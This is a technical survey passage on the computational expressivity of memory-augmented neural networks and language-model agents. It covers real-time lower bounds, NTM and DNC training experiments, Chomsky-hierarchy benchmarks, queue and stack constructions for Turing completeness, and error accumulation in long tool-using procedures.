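There are languages that no Turing machine can recognize in real time, however many tapes it has. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, gave the first explicit example. A lookup task shows how such a limit can be proved. The input is a list of binary words of equal length, followed by a question mark and one more word. The machine must accept if the last word, read backwards, is in the list.

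Suppose the words have ten binary digits and the machine has 100 states, two tapes and four tape symbols. After the question mark it has only ten steps left, so each head can reach at most 21 cells. The state and the contents of these 42 cells can differ in about 2 × 10²⁷ ways, while there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible sets of ten-digit words. Two different sets must therefore leave the machine in the same state with the same symbols within reach. If it is then asked about a word that is in only one of the sets, it gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them. Larger machines fail in the same way on longer words.

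A nondeterministic pushdown automaton can do this task with one step per symbol by guessing which word to push, ignoring the other words, and popping the stored digits as it reads the last word. The task is therefore context-free, and DuSell and Chiang's network can do it in real time if time is measured in controller steps. The two results are compatible because the work needed to update the graph grows with each step. At step t, the pop rule considers about t²/2 pairs of earlier times. A claim that a network runs in real time is therefore incomplete without the amount of work per step.

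The layout of the memory also affects computing time. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that a machine with one tape can simulate one with several tapes in at most about the square of the time. Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg proved in 1972 that a machine with 11k − 9 tapes, each with one head, can simulate a machine with k heads on a single tape without taking longer.

### What "real-time simulation" can mean

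As with the neural state Turing machine, a real-time simulation is only as fast as the machine it simulates. For example, the Turing machine that checks a repeated string by crossing off pairs of symbols needs about two million steps if each half has 1,000 symbols. A network that simulates it in real time also needs at least on the order of two million steps, although its input ends after 2,001 symbols. A machine with a queue could do the task in real time, but it would use a different procedure, storing the first half and comparing it with the second.

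Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) claim in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network with 11 neurons of unbounded precision and no external memory can simulate the small universal Turing machine with six states and four symbols, in time proportional to that machine's number of steps. The figure of 11 is misleading because the proof gives each tape cell its own column of neurons, so a tape with 1,000 cells needs about 11,000 neurons.

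Unlimited precision cannot make up for too few computing steps either. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, the weights are fixed fractions, so each step adds at most a fixed number of digits to the numbers the network stores. After n input symbols, read one per step, the length of these numbers is at most proportional to n, and a Turing machine with several tapes can reproduce all n steps in time proportional to n². Some problems that Turing machines can solve take them longer than that, so no network of this kind can solve those problems in real time.

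## Training experiments

Experiments can show whether gradient descent finds weights like those in the proofs. If a network trained on short inputs gives correct answers on much longer ones, training can find weights that perform the task at the tested lengths, but this does not prove that the same weights work at every length. Failure is more ambiguous, because the design may be incapable of the task, or suitable weights may exist that the training run did not reach.

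In 2016, Graves and colleagues found that in all but one group of tasks, the DNC had to train on easy examples first and move on to harder ones in stages. The order of the examples does not change what a network can compute, so failure without this curriculum would not have been evidence of a limit on the DNC's expressivity.

### Copying sequences longer than those in training

The first tests of this kind on an NTM appeared in *Neural Turing Machines*. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka trained NTMs and an LSTM to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors, then tested the networks on sequences of up to 120 vectors. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible sequences of length 20, so no network could have memorised them all.

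The LSTM copied sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. The longer the sequence, the fewer vectors it got right before its first error. The NTM copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120, it made a few small errors and output one vector twice, which pushed every later vector back by one place. Beyond 128 vectors, its head wrapped around the ring of memory rows and overwrote the start of the sequence.

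The trained NTM's procedure explains both its success and its failures. It writes each vector to the next row, uses content search to jump back to the first row when the end marker arrives, and then reads the rows in order. This procedure does not depend on the length of the sequence. But each move starts from the head's last position, so one positioning error displaces every later read or write. A read head that stayed on one row for an extra step would produce the duplicated vector. Imperfect shifts can cause such an error, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

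In a harder version of the task, the network had to output the sequence a given number of times and then an end marker. The training sequences had 1 to 10 vectors and were repeated 1 to 10 times. Within that range, both the NTM and the LSTM solved the task perfectly. When the sequences were twice as long, the NTM still copied them almost without error, while the LSTM failed. With twice as many repetitions, the NTM still copied fairly accurately, but it output an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh instead of only after the last one.

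Graves, Wayne and Danihelka attribute the failure to how they presented the number of repetitions. The network received it as a single number, scaled so that the training values had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On this scale, 10 repetitions become about 1.6 and 20 become about 5.0, which is far outside the training range. A Turing machine would avoid the problem by keeping a tally on its tape. The NTM's memory had enough rows for a tally of 20, so the failure came from what the network learned rather than from the size of its memory.

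In associative recall, the NTM received a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, and then had to output the item that followed a given one. It learned to store a compressed version of each item in a single memory row. To answer a query, it compressed the query the same way, found the matching row and moved forward one row. An NTM with a feedforward controller trained on lists of up to 6 items was nearly perfect on lists of 12.

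In the sorting task, the NTM received 20 vectors with priorities between −1 and 1 and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities, in order of priority. It learned to choose a memory row for each vector by a roughly linear function of its priority and then read the rows in sequence, without comparing vectors with one another. This method needs more rows to keep the vectors of a longer list apart.

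### Reusing and enlarging the DNC's memory

Graves and colleagues tested whether a DNC could learn to reuse its memory. They gave it ten sequences, 50 vectors in total, and it had to reproduce each sequence before receiving the next. The memory had only 10 rows, and the controller was feedforward, so it could not keep vectors in a hidden state. The trained DNC released rows as it read them and reused them for the next sequence. Ten rows were enough for all 50 vectors because the DNC only needed to store one sequence at a time.

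The researchers also varied the number of memory rows in the trained DNC that followed paths through graphs. They tested it on paths of 1 to 10 connections, in batches of 100. The network appeared to use all its rows, whether it had more or fewer than the 256 used in training. The number of rows stayed fixed during each run.

The graph experiments also suggest that searching was harder to learn than following step-by-step instructions. On a map of the London Underground with 84 connections, the DNC followed seven-step routes correctly 98.8% of the time, but it found four-step shortest routes only 55.3% of the time. The network had ten planning steps regardless of the graph's size, which is few for searching 84 connections, so a lack of computing time may have contributed to the errors.

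Another experiment tested the temporal links by training DNCs to copy sequences of up to 100 vectors, with 20 runs for each setting. Networks with links learned the task whether they used the full link matrix or kept at most five links per row. Their error fell abruptly when they learned a procedure that worked for longer sequences. Networks without links could not easily solve the task, since a DNC has no shifts.

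### Training with millions of rows

Soft reads and writes made networks with large memories impractical to train. The network computes a weight for every row at every step, and ordinary training also stores a copy of the whole memory for each step. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, measured how much physical memory an NTM needed over 100 steps. It needed about 30 megabytes with 64 rows and more than 29 gigabytes with 64,000.

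Sparse access memory (SAM) reads only a few rows of memory at each step, typically four or eight. An index finds the rows that best match the key without checking every row. The network writes either to the rows it has just read or to the row it has left unused the longest. During training, SAM records only the rows that change, and undoes the changes one by one as it computes the gradients backwards through the sequence.

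| Measurement | NTM | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for 100 training steps, 64,000 rows | 29 gigabytes | 7.8 megabytes, plus 53 to set up |
| Time for one step forward and back, 1 million rows | 12 seconds | 7 milliseconds |

Sparse reads also reduce the dilution of content search. In the earlier example with a key strength of 10 and a million rows, the matching row got only 2.2% of the weighting. If the head divides its weighting among only the four best matches, the same row gets more than 99.9%. However, the index is approximate, so it can occasionally miss the right row.

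Rae and colleagues found that SAM learned the original NTM tasks about as well as networks with full soft access, and reached low error faster on associative recall and sorting. They then doubled the maximum difficulty whenever the network's error fell below a threshold. On associative recall, SAM progressed to sequences of more than 4,000 steps, further than the NTM did. SAM had two million rows and the NTM only 64, because the researchers gave both networks the same amount of physical memory. The result therefore shows what sparse access makes possible within that amount of memory, but not how the two designs compare with equal numbers of rows.

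SAM trained on associative recall with sequences of up to 10,000 steps and generalised to sequences of 200,000 steps. This is among the strongest evidence that training can find a procedure that works far beyond the training range. However, the task suits SAM's design because it requires finding one stored item by its content, and SAM has no shifts for moving along a tape.

The same method made a DNC with 2,048 rows about 440 times faster and reduced its memory use by a factor of about 240. These savings do not increase expressivity. SAM's number of rows is fixed during a run, so at bounded precision it is still a finite automaton, like the NTM.

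### Fifteen tasks for networks with stacks and tapes

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared several designs by training 20,910 models on the same 15 tasks, drawn from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. In each task, the network reads an input and then produces an output. The task's level depends on the weakest kind of machine that can turn the input into the output.

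The inputs had 1 to 40 symbols in training and 41 to 500 in the tests. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best training run. Guessing scores about 50% on tasks with two possible output symbols and 20% on tasks with five. Delétang and colleagues counted a score of at least 90% as success. The table gives the scores for a plain recurrent network, one with Joulin and Mikolov's soft stack, and one with a soft tape.

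| Task | Required output | Plain | Stack | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | | | | |
| Even Pairs | Whether the first and last symbols match | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Modular Arithmetic (Simple) | Result modulo 5, no brackets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Parity Check | Whether the number of b's is even | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cycle Navigation | Final position on a ring of five places | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
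| **Deterministic context-free** | | | | |
| Stack Manipulation | A stack's contents after a list of pushes and pops | 56.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse String | The input backwards | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Modular Arithmetic | Result modulo 5, with brackets | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Solve Equation | The unknown in an equation modulo 5 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| **Context-sensitive** | | | | |
| Duplicate String | The input twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
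| Missing Duplicate | The hidden symbol in a repeated string | 52.3 | 55.2 | 100.0 |
| Odds First | Symbols in odd places, then those in even places | 51.0 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Binary Addition | The sum of two numbers | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Binary Multiplication | The product of two numbers | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Compute Sqrt | The square root, rounded down | 54.3 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Bucket Sort | The input in sorted order | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

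The scores largely follow the Chomsky hierarchy. The plain network succeeded only on regular tasks. Adding a stack let it succeed on most of the deterministic context-free tasks, and adding a tape let it succeed on four of the seven context-sensitive ones. During training, the stack had 128 cells and the tape had 256. The researchers enlarged both for longer test inputs, and the trained weights still worked because the controller reads only the top of the stack or the current tape cell.

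The best run measures whether training can find a solution, but not how often it does. Over different random starting weights, the tape network averaged 90.0% on Duplicate String, 76.2% on Odds First and 74.3% on Binary Addition. The tape network also had more chances to succeed. Its best score comes from 180 runs per task, compared with 30 each for the plain and stack networks, because the researchers varied its number of tapes and computing steps. This probably doesn't explain the gap on Duplicate String, where the plain network averaged 50.2% with almost no variation between runs.

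### How the tape network differs from an NTM

The tape network's success is not direct evidence about NTMs, because its memory works differently. Delétang and colleagues adapted it from the Baby-NTM of Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, who argue that an NTM is hard to train because it can address its memory in so many ways. The tape network has only five actions:

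- write to the current cell and move one cell left
- write to the current cell and move one cell right
- write to the current cell and stay
- jump left by the length of the input, without writing
- jump right by the length of the input, without writing

The controller outputs a weight for each action, and the network takes the weighted average of the results. The network has no keys, content search or sharpening. An NTM has no jump whose distance depends on the input length, so it needs content search to return to the start in the copying task. The tape network is given the correct jump distance from outside the network. The jump is very useful for tasks such as Duplicate String, and writing its distance takes more digits as the input grows.

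The tape network can also receive extra steps between reading the input and producing the output. For an input of n symbols, the researchers tried 0, n and 2n extra steps, so the number of steps is still proportional to the input's length.

One trained network duplicated its input string without copying it one cell at a time, as an ordinary Turing machine must. It first wrote the string to the tape. Then, in a single step, it mixed a jump with staying in place. Mixing actions averages the whole tapes they produce, so this left two copies of the string in memory, one shifted by the length of the input. The network then moved to the beginning and read out both copies.

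Soft actions also help explain the stack network's 78.1% on Bucket Sort, a task that a pushdown automaton cannot solve. The network mixed pushing with doing nothing, which let it use its stack as several counters. A soft memory therefore corresponds only approximately to the exact machine it is named after.

### What the failures mean

The plain network failed on Reverse String even though its hidden state had 256 numbers, or 8,192 bits at 32 bits per number, and the longest test string contained only 500 bits. The counting argument therefore does not rule out success at any tested length, but training did not find a suitable encoding. A stack makes the solution easier to find because the network only has to push while it reads and pop while it writes.

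Missing Duplicate is an even clearer case, because it doesn't need a tape. Its input is a binary string written twice in a row, with one symbol hidden. The complete string must contain an even number of 1s, so the hidden symbol is 1 if the visible part has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A finite automaton with two states can keep track of this, so the task is regular, although Delétang and colleagues classify it as context-sensitive. The plain network scored 100% on Parity Check, which requires the same kind of counting, but only 52.3% on Missing Duplicate.

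This may also explain one of their surprising results. A version of DuSell and Chiang's nondeterministic stack scored 100% on Missing Duplicate even when they reduced the stack to a single cell. They suggest that the network found an efficient way to store the string in that cell, but it could also have solved the task by parity, which needs only one bit.

The nondeterministic stack failed on most other tasks beyond the regular level. It scored 62.4% on Reverse String, although it can in principle simulate the single stack that solves the task. Delétang and colleagues suspect that its 24 possible actions were too many. Their version also lacked one of DuSell and Chiang's later improvements, and its high memory use forced them to train with batches of 16 examples instead of 128.

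The Solve Equation task doesn't show a limit of stacks either. The unknown has only five possible values, so a finite controller can evaluate the equation for all five at once and store the intermediate results on the stack. It has to distinguish at most 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of results at a time, which requires a larger controller than ordinary modular arithmetic does, but still one of fixed size. None of the networks learned this method well enough to succeed.

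Binary Multiplication differs from the other tasks because the networks had too few steps for the school method. Multiplying two 250-digit binary numbers that way takes 62,500 single-digit multiplications, and the tape network had about 2,000 steps for an input of that size, including the extra steps. More training could not have taught it to do those multiplications one at a time. Faster methods exist, so this doesn't prove that the task was impossible.

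The stack network also learned a general solution to Reverse String only when the training strings were long enough. When trained on strings of fewer than 10 symbols, it failed on longer ones. There are only 1,022 binary strings of 1 to 9 symbols, so the network could memorise the answers. There are more than two trillion strings of up to 40 symbols, which is too many to memorise.

Even successful networks sometimes became slightly less accurate on longer inputs. Delétang and colleagues suggest that small numerical errors accumulate in the state or memory, as in the analysis of soft stacks. They also acknowledge that suitable weights may exist even where training failed to find them, and that success on inputs up to length 500 does not prove success at every length.

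### Stability in trained stack networks

Das and Mali (2024), in *Exploring Learnability in Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined this loss of accuracy by comparing fully trained stack networks with ones in which they froze either the controller or the weights that govern the stack operations. Frozen weights keep their initial values throughout training, but the stack's contents still change while the network runs.

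All the versions performed similarly on data like the training data. On longer strings from context-sensitive languages, fully trained networks lost up to 60% of their performance, while those with frozen stack weights kept close to 90%. Some weights fit the training data but failed on longer strings, and full training ended with such weights more often. Expressivity cannot explain the advantage of freezing, because a fully trainable network can have any weights that a partly frozen one can.

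Das and Mali explain the results in terms of stability. They call a stack network stable if it makes the same state changes and stack operations as a pushdown automaton on inputs of any length. They claim to prove that an unstable network eventually performs no better than a random one, but the proof does not support such a general conclusion. A network that makes mistakes only on strings containing one rare symbol is unstable by their definition, but it can still be right on every other string, however long. The proof also allows the difference between the network's output and the correct answer to grow without limit, even though the only possible answers are to accept or reject.

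Another of their theorems is that a stable network with every part trained has a lower expected error than any partly frozen version. The proof assumes that gradient descent finds the best weights, which evidently did not happen in their experiments. The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorems. Stogin and colleagues had already constructed stable weights for one kind of soft stack, so a drop in accuracy on long strings does not mean that stable weights are impossible.

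### Causal tests of learnability

To find out what makes a language hard to learn, researchers often generate many training sets, count how often some feature occurs in each, and compare the counts with the networks' errors. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues showed in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (June 2026) that this method can give the wrong answer. Training sets in which a feature is rare tend to come from automata that also differ in other ways, and those differences may affect how hard the automata are to learn.

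The experiments used probabilistic finite automata, which generate strings by choosing each transition at random with given probabilities. A sampling method developed for them isolates the effect of a feature's frequency by drawing a training set in which a chosen transition, state or symbol occurs exactly N times. The method first computes, for every state, the probability that the rest of the string will contain the feature 0, 1, 2 or more times. It uses these probabilities to divide the N occurrences among the strings and then to generate each string with its assigned number. This is much faster than generating training sets at random until one has the right count.

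The two methods gave different trends in an experiment with random automata of 50 states and 10 symbols. When the researchers set how often a symbol occurred, the networks' error on that symbol fell as the number of examples grew. When they only observed the frequency, the error rose until the symbol occurred about 250 times, then fell. The rise came from differences between the automata, because those that rarely produced the symbol were easier to learn overall.

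In another experiment, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used an automaton that generates two kinds of strings, one of which requires computing parity. As the number of parity examples increased, an LSTM's error in one of the parity states fell to about a tenth of a transformer's, while the transformer's error levelled off. They trained each design at only one size and present the comparison as an illustration of their method.

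Comparisons between tasks in the study by Delétang and colleagues could mislead for a similar reason. Missing Duplicate gives a network one output symbol to learn from in each example, while Duplicate String gives it up to 80. A difference between their scores may therefore be unrelated to the language class. Comparisons between networks on the same task are safer, because the networks learn from examples drawn in the same way.

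Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained only LSTMs and transformers without external memory, and only on regular languages. They expect the method to extend to pushdown automata. If it does, researchers could control how often deeply nested brackets occur in a stack network's training data and measure how its errors at that depth change.

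## Language models with external memory

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. If the window and the precision are fixed and the model always picks the most probable token, it is a finite automaton by the counting argument. Developers therefore connect language models to storage outside the window, such as files, tools or a saved transcript of earlier steps. The language model then serves as the controller, usually without further training.

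### A universal machine run by prompts

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) tested whether Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an existing Google language model with 540 billion weights, could control an external memory exactly. The model had to run a universal Turing machine by Neary and Woods with 15 states and two tape symbols. The tape was in an associative memory, a table that returns the value stored under a given name. Each cell's name was its number, and a variable called i held the number of the cell under the head.

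A short program connected the model to the memory, which also held one prompt for each state of the machine. At each step, the program fetched the prompt for the current state, inserted the symbol under the head and sent the result to the model. The model's answer gave the next state, the symbol to write and the direction of the move, and the program updated the memory. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it must write 0, move right and enter state B. If the model answers correctly, the program selects B's prompt, stores 0 in the current cell, i, and adds 1 to i.

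Schuurmans could check the whole system without running a long computation. The prompts never included i or the rest of the tape, so only 29 different prompts were possible. Each state had two, except for one state that needed only one because it does the same thing whichever symbol it reads. Schuurmans sent all 29 prompts to the model, and every answer was correct. By induction, the system reproduces the universal machine on any input, as long as the memory can grow and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

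The language model contributes little to this computing power, because a table with 29 rows could replace it. The memory provides the unlimited storage, and the connecting program adds to cell numbers of any length. But the test shows that a model trained on text can follow a finite set of rules exactly when prompted, without changes to its weights. Getting this to work took considerable effort in 2023. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to prompts with an "else" branch.

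### A tape as a tool

Zubić and colleagues prove a general theorem about controllers of this kind. The controller's tool is an unlimited tape that starts with the input on it. It accepts only commands to read the current cell, write a symbol there, or move one cell left or right. Unlike Schuurmans's memory, the tape needs no cell numbers, so a fixed, finite list of commands is enough however long the tape becomes.

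For every Turing machine with |Q| states and |Γ| tape symbols, Zubić and colleagues construct a controller with O(|Q||Γ|) states that computes the same function. The controller stores the machine's state, the last symbol it read, and whether it must read, write or move next, which takes O(log |Q| + log |Γ|) bits regardless of the input's length. If the tool had finitely many memory states, the controller and tool together would be a finite automaton.

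A controller without the tape needs at least 2ⁿ states to compare two strings of n bits, or about 10³⁰ states for 100 bits. With the tape, one small controller can compare strings of any length, but it needs many tool calls. For strings of 1,000 symbols, the crossing-off procedure takes two million machine steps of up to three calls each, or up to about six million calls.

Zubić and colleagues also build this controller as a one-layer selective state-space model, a recurrent network whose update depends on its current input. Its hidden state h is a list with a single 1, which marks the controller's current state. The update is

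hₜ₊₁ = A(ω) hₜ,

where ω is the tool's latest response and A(ω) is a table of 0s and 1s. All the values are exact at fixed precision. The construction needs a different table for each response, so it does not apply to a network that uses the same table at every step.

The tape can also store the rules of the simulated machine. For a machine with B states, this reduces the controller's hidden state to O(log B) bits, because a universal machine can read the rules from the tape. Without external memory, a network of this kind needs B − 1 numbers in its hidden state to carry out every possible set of B-state rules in one update per symbol. Storing the rules on the tape shrinks only the hidden state, and the network's fixed part must still contain a description of the machine, with length proportional to B log B.

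### Text as a queue

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the separate memory and used the text itself as a queue. At each step, the model reads the two symbols at the front of a long string and appends its answer to the end. The window then moves forward by one symbol. They translated the 15-state universal machine into 2,027 rules, each specifying what to append when the model reads a particular pair of symbols. Given all the rules in a single prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every one correctly.

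Only 16 of the rules append two symbols, and they apply when the head needs a new tape cell. Without these rules, every step would remove one symbol from the queue and add one, so the queue could never grow. The system would then be only as powerful as a Turing machine whose space is proportional to the input's length.

This method is very slow. If the queue has n symbols, one machine step takes 2n model calls when the head moves left, but at least n(n − 1)² + 3n when it moves right. Moves to the right take more calls because the rules have to pass markers around the queue many times. With 100 symbols, one move to the right takes at least 980,400 calls. A program outside the model also has to store the queue and supply two symbols at a time, so the system still depends on unlimited storage outside the window.

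### The context window as a limit on space

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, use the context window itself as the queue. Their transformer's window holds s tokens, each representing a tape symbol and a machine state. To produce the next token, the transformer uses attention to retrieve the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest. Another layer applies the machine's rule and outputs the new token, and the oldest token drops out of the window.

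The number of weights and their precision stay fixed, while the window can grow with the input length n. For any window length s(n) that is at least n and never decreases as n grows, Li and Wang prove that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The left side is the class of problems that such transformers can solve with a window proportional to s(n), and the right side is the class that Turing machines can solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n). The queue construction proves that the transformer can do everything the Turing machine can. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the last s(n) tokens and computing the next token from them.

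In earlier proofs, the window had to hold every token the transformer had produced, so it grew with the running time. In Li and Wang's construction, the window grows only with the space the computation needs. Simulating a machine that takes a million steps on 1,000 cells requires a window of roughly 1,000 tokens. The transformer may still produce about a billion tokens, because each machine step can require a full pass through the queue. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (Salishev, 2026) cites a faster simulation by Li and Wang that takes O(sᶜ) tokens per machine step, for any fixed c > 0.

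A longer window requires a change to the transformer's positional encoding, which represents the distance between tokens as numbers. The transformer uses this encoding to find the oldest token, and Li and Wang's simple formula for it depends on the window length. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, therefore argue that the theorem is about a family of transformers and does not make any single transformer Turing complete. They compare this with Boolean circuits, each of which has a fixed number of inputs. A problem may have a suitable circuit for every input length even though no single circuit works for all lengths.

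The theorem still gives an exact measure of the memory a transformer needs. It resembles the space limits for NTMs whose number of rows grows with the input. However, Li and Wang prove both directions, while the known NTM results give only upper limits.

### Which old text can return to the window

A deployed language model has a fixed context window, so the program around it selects which tokens the model receives at each step. Cui and colleagues show that this selection can affect computing power more than the model does. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can replace earlier text with a shorter summary. If the system keeps only the summary and reads each part of the input once, it is a finite automaton. If it uses the text as a queue and appends one token per step, it has exactly the power of a Turing machine with space proportional to the input's length.

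Cui and colleagues limit their analysis to simple programs that move tokens around. A program with unlimited memory that can run arbitrary Python code is already Turing complete, whatever model it calls.

Salishev studies systems that save a transcript as a series of blocks of limited length. At each step, the model reads only a fixed number of the newest blocks. If the system can only add blocks, it is a finite automaton, however long the transcript becomes. Blocks that leave the window never return, so only the visible blocks and the system's current state can affect the next step. A fixed number of agents that copy visible blocks to one another also form a finite automaton.

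This is consistent with the result on queues. Both systems append text at the end, but the queue model reads from the front, so everything it appends eventually comes back into the window. The model in Salishev's append-only transcript reads from the end, so each new block permanently pushes an older one out of view.

Salishev then adds an operation called PopContext, which deletes the newest block and brings an older one back into view. This turns the transcript into a stack, so the system recognises exactly the deterministic context-free languages. With two such transcripts, the system is Turing complete by the same two-stack construction used for recurrent networks. Each block represents a tape cell, and a move of the head deletes a block from one transcript and adds one to the other. The two transcripts can belong to one agent or to two.

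| How the system manages text | Old text that can return to the window | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | None, apart from what the summary preserves | At most regular languages |
| Adds blocks and shows only the newest | None | Regular languages |
| Can also delete the newest block | Hidden blocks, newest first | Deterministic context-free languages |
| Uses a queue and appends one token per step | All of it, oldest first | Space proportional to the input |
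| Uses a queue and can append two tokens in a step | All of it, oldest first | Turing complete |
| Can delete the newest block from either of two transcripts | All of it, if one transcript stores what the other releases | Turing complete |

Salishev also proves that a deterministic append-only system that keeps running after its input ends must eventually repeat itself, and connects this to the loops that deployed agents sometimes fall into. But the theorem allows a very long delay before the first repetition, since a window of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. If an agent starts looping after a few dozen steps, the cause must be something other than running out of possible states.

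### Stacks built into transformers

Some researchers put a stack inside the transformer instead. In *Stack Attention* (2023), DuSell and Chiang built Joulin and Mikolov's soft stack and their own nondeterministic stack into the attention mechanism. The nondeterministic version learned context-free languages better than a standard transformer did. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) instead uses attention weights over earlier tokens to indicate which token is at the top of the stack.

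*StackTrans* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts soft stacks between the layers of a transformer. Each stack has S places and mixes its actions in the same way as Joulin and Mikolov's stack. The network reads a weighted average of all the places, because training was unstable when it read only the top.

On tasks from the study by Delétang and colleagues, StackTrans improved most over a standard transformer on Cycle Navigation, where accuracy rose from 20% to 100%. That task is regular, so it does not require a stack. On two tasks that do, accuracy rose from 55% to 100% (Reverse String) and from 53% to 92% (Stack Manipulation). Accuracy on Binary Addition stayed at 48%. StackTrans also scored 100% on Missing Duplicate, but computing parity is enough to solve that task.

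The stack in StackTrans cannot grow, although Zhang and colleagues describe the network as a step towards a "Large Pushdown Automata Model". When a push moves an item past the last place, the network discards it. If each place holds d numbers of p bits, a stack of S places can store at most Sdp bits. StackTrans with a fixed attention window is therefore a finite automaton.

Salishev points out a second restriction. To process many tokens in parallel during training, StackTrans runs its stack operations across the layers for a single token instead of from one token to the next. The stack therefore cannot accumulate items as the model reads the text. To work like a pushdown automaton's stack, it would have to carry its contents from token to token, and S would have to be able to grow.

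### Errors and limited budgets

These theorems assume that every step is exact, but deployed agents make mistakes. Schuurmans could rule out mistakes by testing all 29 prompts. An agent that works from a growing transcript constantly receives new prompts, so nobody can test them all in advance.

As with the RL-NTM's random moves, even a small error rate matters in a long computation. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the controller's error rate must be at most about one in 8.7 million calls for it to have an even chance of completing the string comparison's six million calls without an error.

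Several experiments measure how well language models carry out long procedures when they are told exactly what to do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test in which the model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model looks up some words and adds their numbers to a running total. Models were much more accurate when they had to do only one of these steps than when they had to do both.

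*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compares procedures of 5 and 95 steps. For the two models that declined most, the share of answers with the right number of steps was 57 and 54 percentage points lower on the longer procedures, mainly because the models stopped too early. For the most stable model, it was 2.7 points lower. Across the study, 36.9% of answers with the right number of steps had every step correct.

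*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (September 2026) reports a more optimistic result. A language model computed MD5, a standard function that turns a file into a 128-bit code, through a chain of tool calls in which later calls depended on earlier results. The transcript had 196 steps, and the researchers could check the result bit by bit. Without error correction, a system needs an error rate below about 0.35% per step to have an even chance of completing 196 steps correctly.

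The researchers made the arithmetic more reliable by repeating basic operations and taking the most common answer. If each attempt is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority answer from three attempts is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Longer computations need more attempts per operation, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Repetition does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Zubić and colleagues leave open the question of noisy tools and whether training can find suitable controllers.

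A fixed limit on tool calls also rules out Turing completeness, even if every call is exact and the memory is unlimited. An agent that may make at most T calls to a tape tool can visit at most T + 1 cells, and it always stops. With a limit of 196 calls, the crossing-off procedure could compare strings of only about five symbols.
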